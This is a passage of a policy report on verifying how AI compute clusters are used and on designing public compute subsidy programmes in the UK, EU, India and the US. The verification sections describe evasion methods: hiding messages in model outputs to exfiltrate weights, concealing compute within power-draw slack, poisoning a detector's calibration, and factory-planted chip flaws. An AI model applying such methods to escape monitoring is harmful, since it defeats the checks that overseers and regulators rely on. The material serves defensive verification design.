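|---|---|---|
| Operation counter on the chip | How many operations the chip performed | What they were for |
| Sealed companion processor | Which data and instructions entered and left the chip | What chips without one were doing |
| Attestation by secure hardware | That a particular program ran on a particular chip | Whether the chip also ran something else, unless logging is permanent |
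| Rerun on a trusted cluster | That the declared training leads to the declared model | Whether other work took place |
| Network tap | What entered and left the cluster | Work whose results stayed inside |
| Power or current sensor | Whether activity fits the declaration | What any undeclared work was |

**Operation counters** would give a regulator the FLOP total without assumptions about utilisation. The H100 already counts its operations and memory traffic, so these counters are the cheapest starting point. But Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, who can access them through the firmware. A design by James Petrie would instead spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each tracking how much computation the owner is still allowed. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up about 0.5%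 of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for protection against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

A **companion processor** is a separate device that does the monitoring. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed box that holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" through which all data and instructions pass. The processor could count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign statements about the run without revealing anything else about it. By accounting for everything the chip did, it could also help show that something did not happen. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such a processor would be easier to audit than an AI chip because it is smaller and simpler, and its maker could publish the design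 without giving away trade secrets. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had yet built one, tested one against physical attack or published an estimate of how much it would slow the AI chip.

**Attestation** is closer to practical use, because cloud companies already sell it to customers who want to hide their data from the provider. The chip starts only with approved software, keeps the customer's data encrypted and signs a certificate identifying the program it ran. An inspector and a developer could agree on a test program, run it on the developer's model and learn only the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

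The technology has improved since then, but it does not yet cover a large cluster. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 left both its main memory and its direct links to other chips unencrypted. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Nvidia's newer B300 can protect a group of up to eight chips. A 90-day training run at the EU threshold takes about 3,800 H100s at 34% utilisation. The certificate for a B300 group still doesn't cover the software and routing tables that control the network between its chips, so a customer has to trust the data centre's operator about those.

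The security record of such hardware is also mixed. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's secure-hardware technologies in 2024. A flaw in the chip itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

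### Watching the cluster's connections

Inspectors can add sensors and network taps to existing data centres from the outside, so they do not have to trust the developer's chips. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the developer stores the traffic. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work to check whether it produces the same output. If the developer misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one.

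Passive splitters in the optical fibre give each side a copy of the traffic, so neither has to trust the other's electronics. The developer can confirm that only hashes leave, and the inspector can confirm that nobody altered them. The gateway also overwrites unused fields in each packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a developer could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the timing of the packets.

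The developer could still hide information in the model's answers. A model usually has several acceptable next words, and the choice among them can carry a secret message. The designers estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get past the checks. For 200,000 chips that each write 2,000 tokens a second, this is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making inference exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The gateway would also do little about a secret model whose work stays inside the cluster, such as one that runs AI research there and sends out only brief conclusions. So far the design exists only as a software simulation. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

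### Tests with power sensors in 2026

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter might seem to limit how much hidden work is possible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a dishonest operator could hide. In simplified form, the limit set by energy is

hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

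The spread is wide because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for something else.

In the worst case, hidden work on Nvidia A100 chips could equal 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the energy of honest work hid at least 41%. When the inspector could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose further restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that figure held for Larkfield's 40,000 H100s, 5.9% of their peak capacity over 83 days would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the EU threshold.

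Variation in a GPU's supply current over time reveals more about its workload than the total does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23 hours of idling, inference and training. He then fitted a detector only to the declared activities, idling and inference, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

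This approach needs no examples of cheating, which is an advantage over workload classification. Two other studies from 2026, which Kimpson summarises, trained classifiers that reached 97% and 98% accuracy. However, detection fell to as low as 43% when the operator disguised training in a way that was missing from the classifier's examples. In one study, an additional test raised detection to at least 98%.

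The detector is vulnerable while honest work is being recorded to set its alarm level, because an operator who trains a model during that recording calibrates the detector to accept training. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly run hidden training themselves to check that the alarm still works.

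The test used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a large language model. If each chip had its own monitor and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from the declaration at once, as they would in a large training run, but Kimpson did not test this approach.

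### Making tampering visible

A dishonest owner has physical possession of the chips and can spend years attacking them. Ansari argues that verification hardware only needs to be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves marks an inspector can find. It doesn't need to be tamper-proof, meaning impossible to defeat. The IAEA seals nuclear material on the same principle. If a seal is broken, someone has to explain why, even though the seal doesn't stop a theft.

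Random inspections can work even if they cover only a small share of the chips. If a developer disabled the fingerprints on 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and each attack left a visible mark, inspecting about 230 chips at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that had been altered. To avoid that risk, the developer would have to alter all 1,000 without leaving a trace.

How hard it is to defeat a chip's security depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid paperwork to attack mainly the software, which existing security features can largely prevent. Well-funded criminals could extract keys by measuring a chip's power use. States have laboratories that can rewire a chip with an ion beam, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical even for them. A state would do better to plant a flaw at the factory, because the flaw would be in every chip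 and leave no sign of later tampering. To find it, inspectors would have to take some chips apart and compare them with the published design.

Tamper-evidence can reveal a violation too late to prevent harm, a limitation that is easy to miss in the comparison with nuclear inspections. An inspector who finds a broken seal a month after a training run may be able to punish the developer, but the model already exists. For a model that is dangerous as soon as it is trained, inspections would have to take place during the run.

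### The cost to performance

Developers will resist a method that slows their chips. Shavit expects them to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. His scheme pauses the chips to save fingerprints, stores checkpoints that can take up terabytes each, and uses compute for the reruns. He doesn't estimate the total overhead.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much secure hardware slows AI work in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same work on Nvidia's B200 chips with the protection on and off. Inference slowed by 1% to 3% on a well-configured system and by 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in a low figure, but they also published the higher one. On a training run that costs $70 million, a 2% slowdown would add about $1.4 million and a 35% slowdown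 about $25 million.

The figures for inference may not apply to training. Part of the overhead comes from encrypting traffic between chips, and training a large model requires a lot of this traffic.

### Several weak checks or one strong one

Since every method has a gap, Baker and colleagues recommend using several that fail in different ways. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four checks on its own:

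- security features built into the chips;
- network taps;
- power and other sensors, combined with reruns on a trusted cluster;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence agencies.

Suppose four independent layers of verification each have a 60% chance of exposing a violation. A violator would escape all four with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so together they would catch 97% of violations. A single method that catches 90% of violations would miss almost four times as many.

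The calculation assumes that the layers are independent. If an operation counter and an attestation certificate rely on the same firmware, one flaw defeats both, so the second adds almost nothing. A network tap and an engineer willing to report violations do not share that weakness. The layers also have to cover the same violation. Three reliable ways to confirm the declared training run do not make up for a poor chance of detecting undeclared work on the same cluster.

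More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the four checks wrongly flags 5% of honest developers, 19% of them will trigger at least one alarm. An inspector could require two alarms before opening an investigation, which would cut the share of honest developers investigated to 1.4% but reduce the share of violations caught from 97% to 82%. As with workload classification, inspectors should respond to a single alarm only by asking the developer about it, and can save intrusive inspections for when a second check also raises an alarm.

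Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think states could eventually build all six layers. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones. The three that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Which methods are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they were to use. The table shows the ones relevant to verifying what a cluster was used for.

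| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, providers' billing records, workload classification with cooperative customers, rough power monitoring |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Attestation based on commercial secure hardware, workload classification that withstands evasion |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters, fingerprints with reruns, companion processors, attestation that withstands attack by a state |
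| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed cryptographically |

These are one author's judgements, based on published work, and companies or governments may have made progress in secret. A domestic regulator can rely largely on existing methods, because it has legal powers over the companies and they have much to lose by lying. A treaty between rivals would depend most on counters, proof of training and companion processors, which are among the least mature methods. Physical inspection also suits a treaty, but it is ready now.

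Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Work that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. In the meantime, chip production may spread to countries that would not require them. Ansari estimates that production will stop being as concentrated as it is now between 2032 and 2036.

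Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that greater access can often make up for missing technology. A national regulator could send engineers to Larkfield's offices to read the training logs. The engineers could then choose 20 random hours from the 83-day run and watch the company's cluster repeat them from the nearest checkpoints. If a tenth of the record were false, 20 samples would have an 88% chance of including a false one. Repeating those hours would cost about $700,000, or 1% of the run's $70 million cost. Larkfield's engineers could still rig the machines used for the test, so a rival government would want to bring its own hardware.

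## Designing a subsidised access programme

A government that runs a compute cluster can decide beforehand who uses it and read each user's chip-hours from its own records, whereas an inspector who visits a private cluster has to work out afterwards what its chips were doing. Several governments now supply compute to universities and small companies, or help them pay for it. Sastry and colleagues caution that small design details can decide whether a compute policy does more good than harm. Results so far vary widely. In 2026 British start-ups asked for more chip-hours than the country's largest public machine could supply in a year, while India at one point had assigned only 38% of the chips that companies had committed to its programme.

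### Where the compute comes from

The most direct form of subsidised access is a public supercomputer. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of two, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), describes both in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Zenith uses AMD chips. The government has committed £1 billion to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

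The EU does the same on a larger scale through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body that buys its supercomputers. It has selected 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with training and expert help, and 13 linked sites called antennas. The largest are each expected to have about 25,000 advanced AI chips, according to EuroHPC JU's March 2026 presentation *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*.

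Owning the machine lets a government devote a large part of it to a single training run, control physical access and reclaim computing time in an emergency. But an owned chip costs nearly as much idle as in use. If a government buys an H100 for $34,000, its price in 2022, instead of renting one for $2 an hour, it must use the chip for 17,000 hours to recover the price, not counting power, buildings and staff. That is almost two years of constant use, or almost four years if the chip is idle half the time. At a rental rate of $0.85 an hour, which is implied by Heim and Koessler's estimate of training costs, recovering the price would take more than four and a half years of constant use.

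Buying computing time from cloud companies avoids the wait for construction and gives users current chips, but the government owns nothing afterwards. Britain tried this in summer 2026. *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in credits with approved providers, about £8 million in all. Applications opened on 17 July and closed a week later, and the government expected projects to start in August. The science department planned to make a cloud service a regular part of AIRR (DSIT, 2026).

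In India's programme, private companies keep the chips and the government negotiates the price. Providers bid to supply each type of chip, the lowest bid sets the hourly rate, and the government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. In March 2025 the average rate was ₹115 per chip-hour, according to a reply in the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). A 40% subsidy brings that to ₹69, close to the ₹65 that PIB, the government's press office, advertised in February 2026.

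Few people training a large model will pay the average rate of ₹65, because that average includes much weaker chips. The website veda.ng lists an on-demand rate of ₹153 for an H100, taken from a government price table of May 2025. A full subsidy reduces this to ₹92. Still, the method brought in chips quickly. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that India had 38,231 chips by March 2026, against a target of 10,000.

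With a voucher, the government pays part of the bill and the user chooses the provider. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, with a budget of up to C$300 million, works much like this for small and medium-sized companies, and several Chinese cities issue compute vouchers. Users can choose the chips that suit their work, so officials don't have to guess which types users will want. But if chips are scarce, some of the subsidy will go to providers through higher prices.

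A government can also promise to buy time on machines that have not been built yet. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU and its member states will be "anchor" customers of up to seven very large, industry-led sites. The guaranteed income helps the builders raise money. ERA Portal Austria (2026) puts the public share at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more.

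EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires a site to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factories. The largest factory has 25,000 chips, so a site would need 75,000 to 100,000. At the H100's speed and 34% utilisation, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 34 days.

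The United States mostly pools resources that other organisations already have. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and connects researchers with federal supercomputers, company cloud credits, datasets and models. The National Science Foundation leads it, working with 13 other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

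California may add a state programme. SB 53 created a consortium to plan a public cloud cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by 1 January 2027.

| Programme | Form | Compute | Public money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Pooled public machines and company contributions | Varies with what partners offer | $35 million over five years for an operations centre | Moving from pilot to lasting programme |
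| UK AIRR | Public supercomputers and a cloud pilot | 5,448 GH200 chips in Bristol, plus Zenith | £1 billion for expansion by 2030 | Running, with small grants open and the larger 2026 rounds closed |
| EU AI Factories | Public supercomputers | 19 sites, the largest with about 25,000 chips each | About €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, including other supercomputers | Opening in stages |
| EU gigafactories | Advance purchase of time | Up to seven sites | Up to €10 billion | Choosing builders |
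| IndiaAI Mission | Discounted private chips | 38,231 chips | ₹103.7 billion for the whole mission | Running, with 10,000 more chips planned |

### Who may apply and who gets in

Public programmes generally leave out the largest AI companies but differ on whether to favour science or business. NAIRR serves researchers, teachers and students. The EU reserves up to 30% of its share of supercomputer time for industrial users, and small companies pay nothing, according to slides from the ADR Association (2025). In India, government bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, and start-ups and small companies ran 46.

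Reserving a share for each group prevents the best-organised applicants from taking all the compute. It also makes the judging fairer, because a university's proposal to study how models reason is hard to compare with a start-up's plan to sell a model. Britain runs a separate competition for start-ups through its Sovereign AI unit, which assesses strategic relevance, technical quality, growth plans and the need for compute. DIGIT named the first six companies to receive compute time, including Cosine and Odyssey.

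Small requests don't justify an elaborate review. At $0.85 an hour, 10,000 chip-hours are worth about $8,500, and convening a panel of professors could easily cost more. For requests of this size, UKRI has a member of staff read the application, and aims to give successful applicants access a month after they apply. The EU's Playground route takes small users in order of arrival and gives them access within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*.

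For larger requests, Britain has used applicants as reviewers. Under the *AI open access call* (2026), applicants each had to review up to five other proposals or have their own rejected. This provides enough reviewers however many people apply, but competitors read each other's plans and have a reason to mark them down. UKRI reduced this incentive by dividing applicants into pools, so that nobody's scores affected the ranking of their own proposal.

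UKRI then sorts proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery when the top or middle tier contains more good proposals than UKRI can supply with compute. Reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but small differences in score between strong proposals mean little. A lottery settles those cases with little effort and without favouring well-known laboratories. It would be a poor way to allocate a whole supercomputer, since one unlucky draw could exclude the only team able to use it.

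### How large a grant should be

Isambard-AI shows what a national machine can and can't do. The GH200 contains a processor with the same 16-bit peak speed as an H100. If all 5,448 chips trained one model for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) at 34% utilisation, the usual hardware formula gives

5,448 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 34% utilisation, the run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 1.4 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a seventh of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the American state laws. At 20% utilisation it would use 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, short of the EU threshold, and at 60% it would use 2.5 × 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at 34% would take about 21 months, and matching the estimate for Grok 4 would take more than eight years, during which all other users would have to stop work.

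No ordinary grant comes near this. The table treats every chip as an H100 at 34% utilisation.

| Grant | Chip-hours | Chips in constant use | FLOP | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, three months | 10,000 | 5 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.1% |
| UK Rapid Access, three months | 20,000 | 9 | 2.4 × 10²² | 0.2% |
| EU Fast Lane, three months | 50,000 | 23 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.6% |
| Largest in the UK open access call, 12 months | 1.4 million | 160 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 17% |
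| Sarvam's 4,096 chips in India, for 90 days | 8.8 million | 4,096 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 107% |
| All of Isambard-AI, for 90 days | 11.8 million | 5,448 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 142% |

*AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* sets out the limits of the two smallest British access routes. These routes provide enough compute to test code, run an existing model or fine-tune a small one, but not to train a general-purpose model. Reaching even the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for such models takes about 83,000 chip-hours. A team that needs this much has to win a larger grant or combine several small ones, but UKRI requires each small project to stand on its own.

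A programme with a fixed budget can support many users or a few large projects. The open access call had 8 million chip-hours, enough for 160 grants of the minimum size (50,000) or five of the maximum. Using the whole budget to train a single model would have provided about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. An earlier round offered 50,000 to 150,000 hours per project from a budget of 2 million, according to UKRI, so the maximum British grant has grown more than ninefold.

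India took a much bigger risk on one company. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam, a start-up that builds language models, received 4,096 H100s from the provider Yotta. At 34% utilisation, those chips would take 84 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Sarvam has since released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. If they had failed, a large part of the programme's early capacity would have gone to one failed project.

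Short grants stop users from holding chips they don't need, but research rarely keeps to a timetable. UKRI gives its smallest projects three months and extends them only in exceptional cases. A team that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for 50% more. In the EU, EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* also has a three-month limit, with approval in four working days, while projects above 50,000 chip-hours can last up to a year. A good compromise would be to give large projects a small allocation first and release the rest once the team has shown that its code works.

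### What users pay

Access to the British and European machines is free, as EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* confirm for the AI Factories. In return, AI Factory users agree to acknowledge the support in their publications, take part in events and submit a final report. Free access reaches people whom even a small fee would exclude, such as doctoral students with no research budget, but it also gives applicants no reason to request less than the most they might use.

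British companies that receive free compute must still fund part of the project themselves, because subsidy rules limit how much of a project's cost the compute can make up. For a small company, the limit is 70% for industrial research and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. If a small company receives £450,000 of compute for experimental development, the whole project must cost at least £1 million, so the company has to find at least £550,000 for salaries and other costs. This keeps out applicants with no real commitment to the project, but also some good ones that have no investors yet.

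A partial price like India's gives users a reason to economise. A company that pays 60% of the bill will probably release chips it isn't using, and officials can learn something about demand from its willingness to pay. But 60% of the bill for a large training run is still a large expense. Sarvam's project would cost ₹2.47 billion, of which the subsidy covered ₹987 million, or 40%.

Some governments ask for a stake in the companies they subsidise, or for the chance to invest in them later. India is set to take 1% to 2% of Sarvam through securities linked to its subsidised compute (*Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, Free Press Journal). The stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's valuation of $1.5 billion. The subsidy was worth about $11 million at ₹90 to the dollar, so taxpayers could get back more than they spent. Britain's Sovereign AI unit obtained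 a right of first refusal on later investments in some of the start-ups it gave compute to. Such terms suit companies better than universities, and they give the government a financial interest in firms that it may also have to regulate.

Prices could vary by user. Small grants and academic research could stay free, while companies with large requests could pay a modest rate for each chip-hour they reserved, whether or not they used it.

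### Support staff

Access to chips is of little use to a team that can't run them efficiently. Suppose a start-up receives a million chip-hours but reaches only 20% utilisation because its chips are often idle until data arrives. An engineer who raises this to 34% gives the start-up 70% more computation from the same grant. At $0.85 per chip-hour, the extra computation is worth about $600,000, several times the engineer's salary.

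Most programmes provide some technical support. The EU helps beginners get started and gives larger users access to experts at the AI Factory that hosts them. In Britain's cloud pilot, the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, supplies research software engineers to the companies that need them. Cloud users need more help with choosing services and controlling costs than with maintaining machines, since a badly configured job can use up its credits in days.

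New federal money in the United States mainly pays for support. On 1 September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre to run NAIRR's website, train its users and coordinate its compute providers. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with $35 million over five years. One year's funding, $7 million, would rent the chips for about one run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Security conditions

Public machines attract thieves and spies for the same reasons private ones do, and they have more users. UKRI accepts only official email addresses that identify each team member, and expects teams to check their international partners. Sovereign AI vets the companies it supports before giving them access. In the cloud pilot, users who break the operating rules can face criminal liability, including imprisonment.

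These conditions cover who the users are and how they behave on the system, but officials also have to consider what users will train. The size of a grant is a poor guide to this. A grant of 83,000 chip-hours could train a protein model like AlphaFold 2, and the British open access call offered up to 1.4 million and named engineering biology as a priority. Applicants to that call reviewed each other's proposals and scored how they would handle ethical issues, but these reviewers might know nothing about biological weapons. A specialist should read every proposal to train a biological model, however little compute it requests.

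The operator of a public computing facility can also fill the role of a compute provider in a reporting scheme. It knows who all its users are and doesn't risk losing customers by reporting to the regulator. Any grant large enough to cross a compute threshold could require the user to notify the regulator before training begins.

Britain reserves the right to pause projects when a high-priority project or an urgent national need requires the machine. This is an advantage of public ownership, since a government that relied on cloud credits would have to buy extra time at the market price. A training run that saves checkpoints regularly loses little work in a pause, but a start-up may miss the date by which it promised investors a model, so UKRI commits to giving as much notice as possible and helping to reschedule the work.

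### Queues

Free compute soon attracts more applicants than a programme can serve. In its first three months, Britain's start-up route received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million chip-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million chip-hours a year if every chip ran continuously. The average request was for around 330,000 chip-hours, well within the route's limit of a million.

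Sovereign AI took this as a sign of ambition and doubled the compute for start-ups. The requests probably overstate the need, because asking for more carried no penalty and applicants may have expected to receive less than they asked for. Even if they needed only a quarter of the hours, that would have taken up more than a third of the machine for a year. Doubling the share for start-ups also lengthens the queue for researchers unless new chips arrive at the same time.

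Slow reviews delay projects even when chips are available. EuroHPC JU takes four months to review large requests under its traditional scientific route and six months for the largest. Training runs are growing so fast that a proposal to study how the largest models behave could be out of date before the work starts. The newer AI routes are much quicker, and EuroHPC JU considers requests for large industrial projects twice a month.

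### Idle chips

India has had the opposite problem. Veda.ng cites an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI, the agency in charge, to its providers. Of the 33,099 chips that providers had committed, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. Most of the unused chips had never been assigned, which points to slow approvals, too few suitable applicants or the wrong types of chip more than to careless users.

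Official figures also suggest low use. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). India's 38,231 chips could supply that in ten days. The approved total may leave out the companies building large models, since Sarvam's chips alone could use that many hours in about three months.

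In October a senior official admitted that "there is not enough uptake" of subsidised compute in India. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) describes two remedies. Providers will probably be allowed to sell spare computing time worldwide at commercial rates. The government will also buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 chips in advance and pass it on to users as they apply.

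The first remedy costs the government little and keeps the providers in business, although chips rented to foreign companies don't help Indian researchers. The second moves the risk of idle chips from the providers to taxpayers. An official gave example rates of ₹57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for AMD's MI300X. If the government paid for every hour, 10,000 chips would cost ₹25 billion to ₹74 billion over five years, about a quarter to nearly three-quarters of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Neither remedy helps if slow approvals are the cause.

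Price probably explains part of why Britain, where access is free, has a queue while India, where users pay, has idle chips. But India also has about seven times as many chips as Isambard-AI. A programme could make the causes clearer by publishing each month how many chips it has, how many it has assigned and how many are running, along with the hours requested and the average wait. If the number of unassigned chips grew, officials would know they needed to fix their approvals before buying more hardware.

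### Ageing hardware

AI chips lose value quickly. Dawn in Cambridge, formerly Britain's second machine, had 1,024 Intel chips and had supported over 350 projects, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. In October 2026, UKRI removed Dawn from its small-grant route and added Zenith. Zenith is part of a £36 million upgrade that insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) describes as a sixfold increase in power. Users had to move from Intel's chips to AMD's. This kind of move can require rewriting and retesting code, so a programme that changes its hardware also needs to budget for engineers.

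Even large expansions may not keep up with the industry. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 119 times larger after five years. A twentyfold expansion of AIRR over the same period would still shrink its share of the total to about a sixth of what it was. This matters more to researchers who want to study models comparable to those of the leading companies than to a biologist with a fixed problem, who benefits from any increase.

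India's five-year purchases carry the same risk. By the end of the contract, users may prefer paying for a newer chip to taking an old one at a discount. A government that wants to guarantee providers an income could instead commit a sum each year and let users spend it on whichever chips are current.

### Donated credits and late money

A programme that relies on donated compute has to take what its donors offer. Government Executive (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that NAIRR has linked with researchers. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), by the grant-application adviser Granted, describes a pilot that depended on a small team and the goodwill of its compute suppliers. Donations let NAIRR start without waiting for Congress to pay for a cluster. But a company can reduce its contribution when its own customers need the chips, and researchers who learn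 to work with one company's services are likely to keep buying them. Researchers who want to publish an unflattering study of a donor's model may also hesitate to depend on that donor for compute.

The operations centre extends NAIRR's life but doesn't remove this dependence, because its budget is mainly for coordination and support. No law formally establishes the programme yet, though MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to do so. Until Congress passes one, NAIRR will depend on the NSF's annual budget and the priorities of whoever runs the agency.

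The European gigafactories show that programmes that promise public money can stall as well. EuroHPC JU first planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later. It invited them on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November, then moved the deadline to 3 December for one group of bids and 4 February 2027 for the other because some member states had not finished their budget procedures. Most of the public money must come from the EU budget that begins in 2028. Builders have 18 months from selection to start operating, so the first sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028, about three years after the leading companies had clusters of similar size.

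## Using subsidised access to steer AI development

The effect of subsidised compute on AI development depends on who receives it and the conditions attached. A million free chip-hours costs the government the same whether it goes to a start-up building a chatbot or a university testing chatbots for hidden flaws. Sastry and colleagues call steering AI in this way "allocation" and discuss four purposes for it: favouring beneficial uses, spreading capacity more widely, changing the pace of progress, and pursuing joint projects with other countries. Most public spending on compute, however, is meant to strengthen a country's own AI industry.

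### What allocation could achieve

Companies tend to neglect work whose benefits they can't charge for, such as research on how AI fails. Compute subsidies can support some of this work. Sastry and colleagues also suggest timing the subsidies so that technologies that reduce a risk arrive before the ones that create it, a principle known as differential technological development. A government that expects AI to make hacking easier could pay now for models that find and repair software flaws, then give hospitals free compute to run them.

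The argument for starting early is that any given capability gets cheaper over time. Once people can achieve a dangerous capability with a few chips that no regulator tracks, withholding compute stops working, and a defence built earlier on a large cluster may be the best protection left. The plan fails if no defence is possible or if the people at risk don't adopt one in time.

Spreading computing capacity across countries mainly means helping poorer ones. Many lack the power supply and trained staff for a large data centre, so building one there takes years. Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving part of existing clusters for these countries at a subsidised price in the meantime. They also see a conflict between spreading capacity and safety. Governments with weak institutions are less able to prevent misuse or the resale of chips, but excluding them would shut out many of the countries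 with the least compute. Within a country, the aim of spreading capacity is to keep a few firms from controlling the technology.

Subsidies can speed up AI development as a whole, though Sastry and colleagues expect this to get harder as private investment grows. Slowing it down requires control over the supply of chips. A quota on chip production would raise prices, which would hurt poor users most, and would not let the government decide who gets the chips. A "compute reserve" would instead buy most or all leading chips at market price and release them at a rate it considered safe. It might review the evidence every six months and fill only half of each order if progress looked too fast.

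A reserve would be very expensive. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the world would add about 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Even at half the H100's 2022 price, buying them all would cost about $425 billion, although the reserve could recover part of this by leasing the chips for low-risk work. The reserve would also give its managers great power over a whole field. Sastry and colleagues leave open whether anyone should have that power.

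The fourth idea is a jointly funded international AI project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics laboratory. The members of CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project share costs that are too high for a single university or even some countries, and all three projects have included geopolitical rivals. The EU's supercomputer programme also pools money, but only among friendly states. If rivals ran an AI project together, a partner that left could take a copy of the model's weights, a problem CERN doesn't have.

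### Industrial policy

*NAIRR at 2 years*, the National Science Foundation's account of the American programme, credits it with "reinforcing American leadership" and keeping the country competitive in a global AI race. Britain judges start-ups partly on their growth plans, India is set to take shares in Sarvam, and the EU has promised to be a customer of industry-led gigafactories. Pursuing these goals may be a good use of public money, but a programme can fully meet them without making AI any safer.

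A single grant can serve both commercial and social aims, as when a start-up builds tools for cyberdefence. These aims conflict when officials have to turn down a promising company because its plans are dangerous, or fund a useful project that will never make money.

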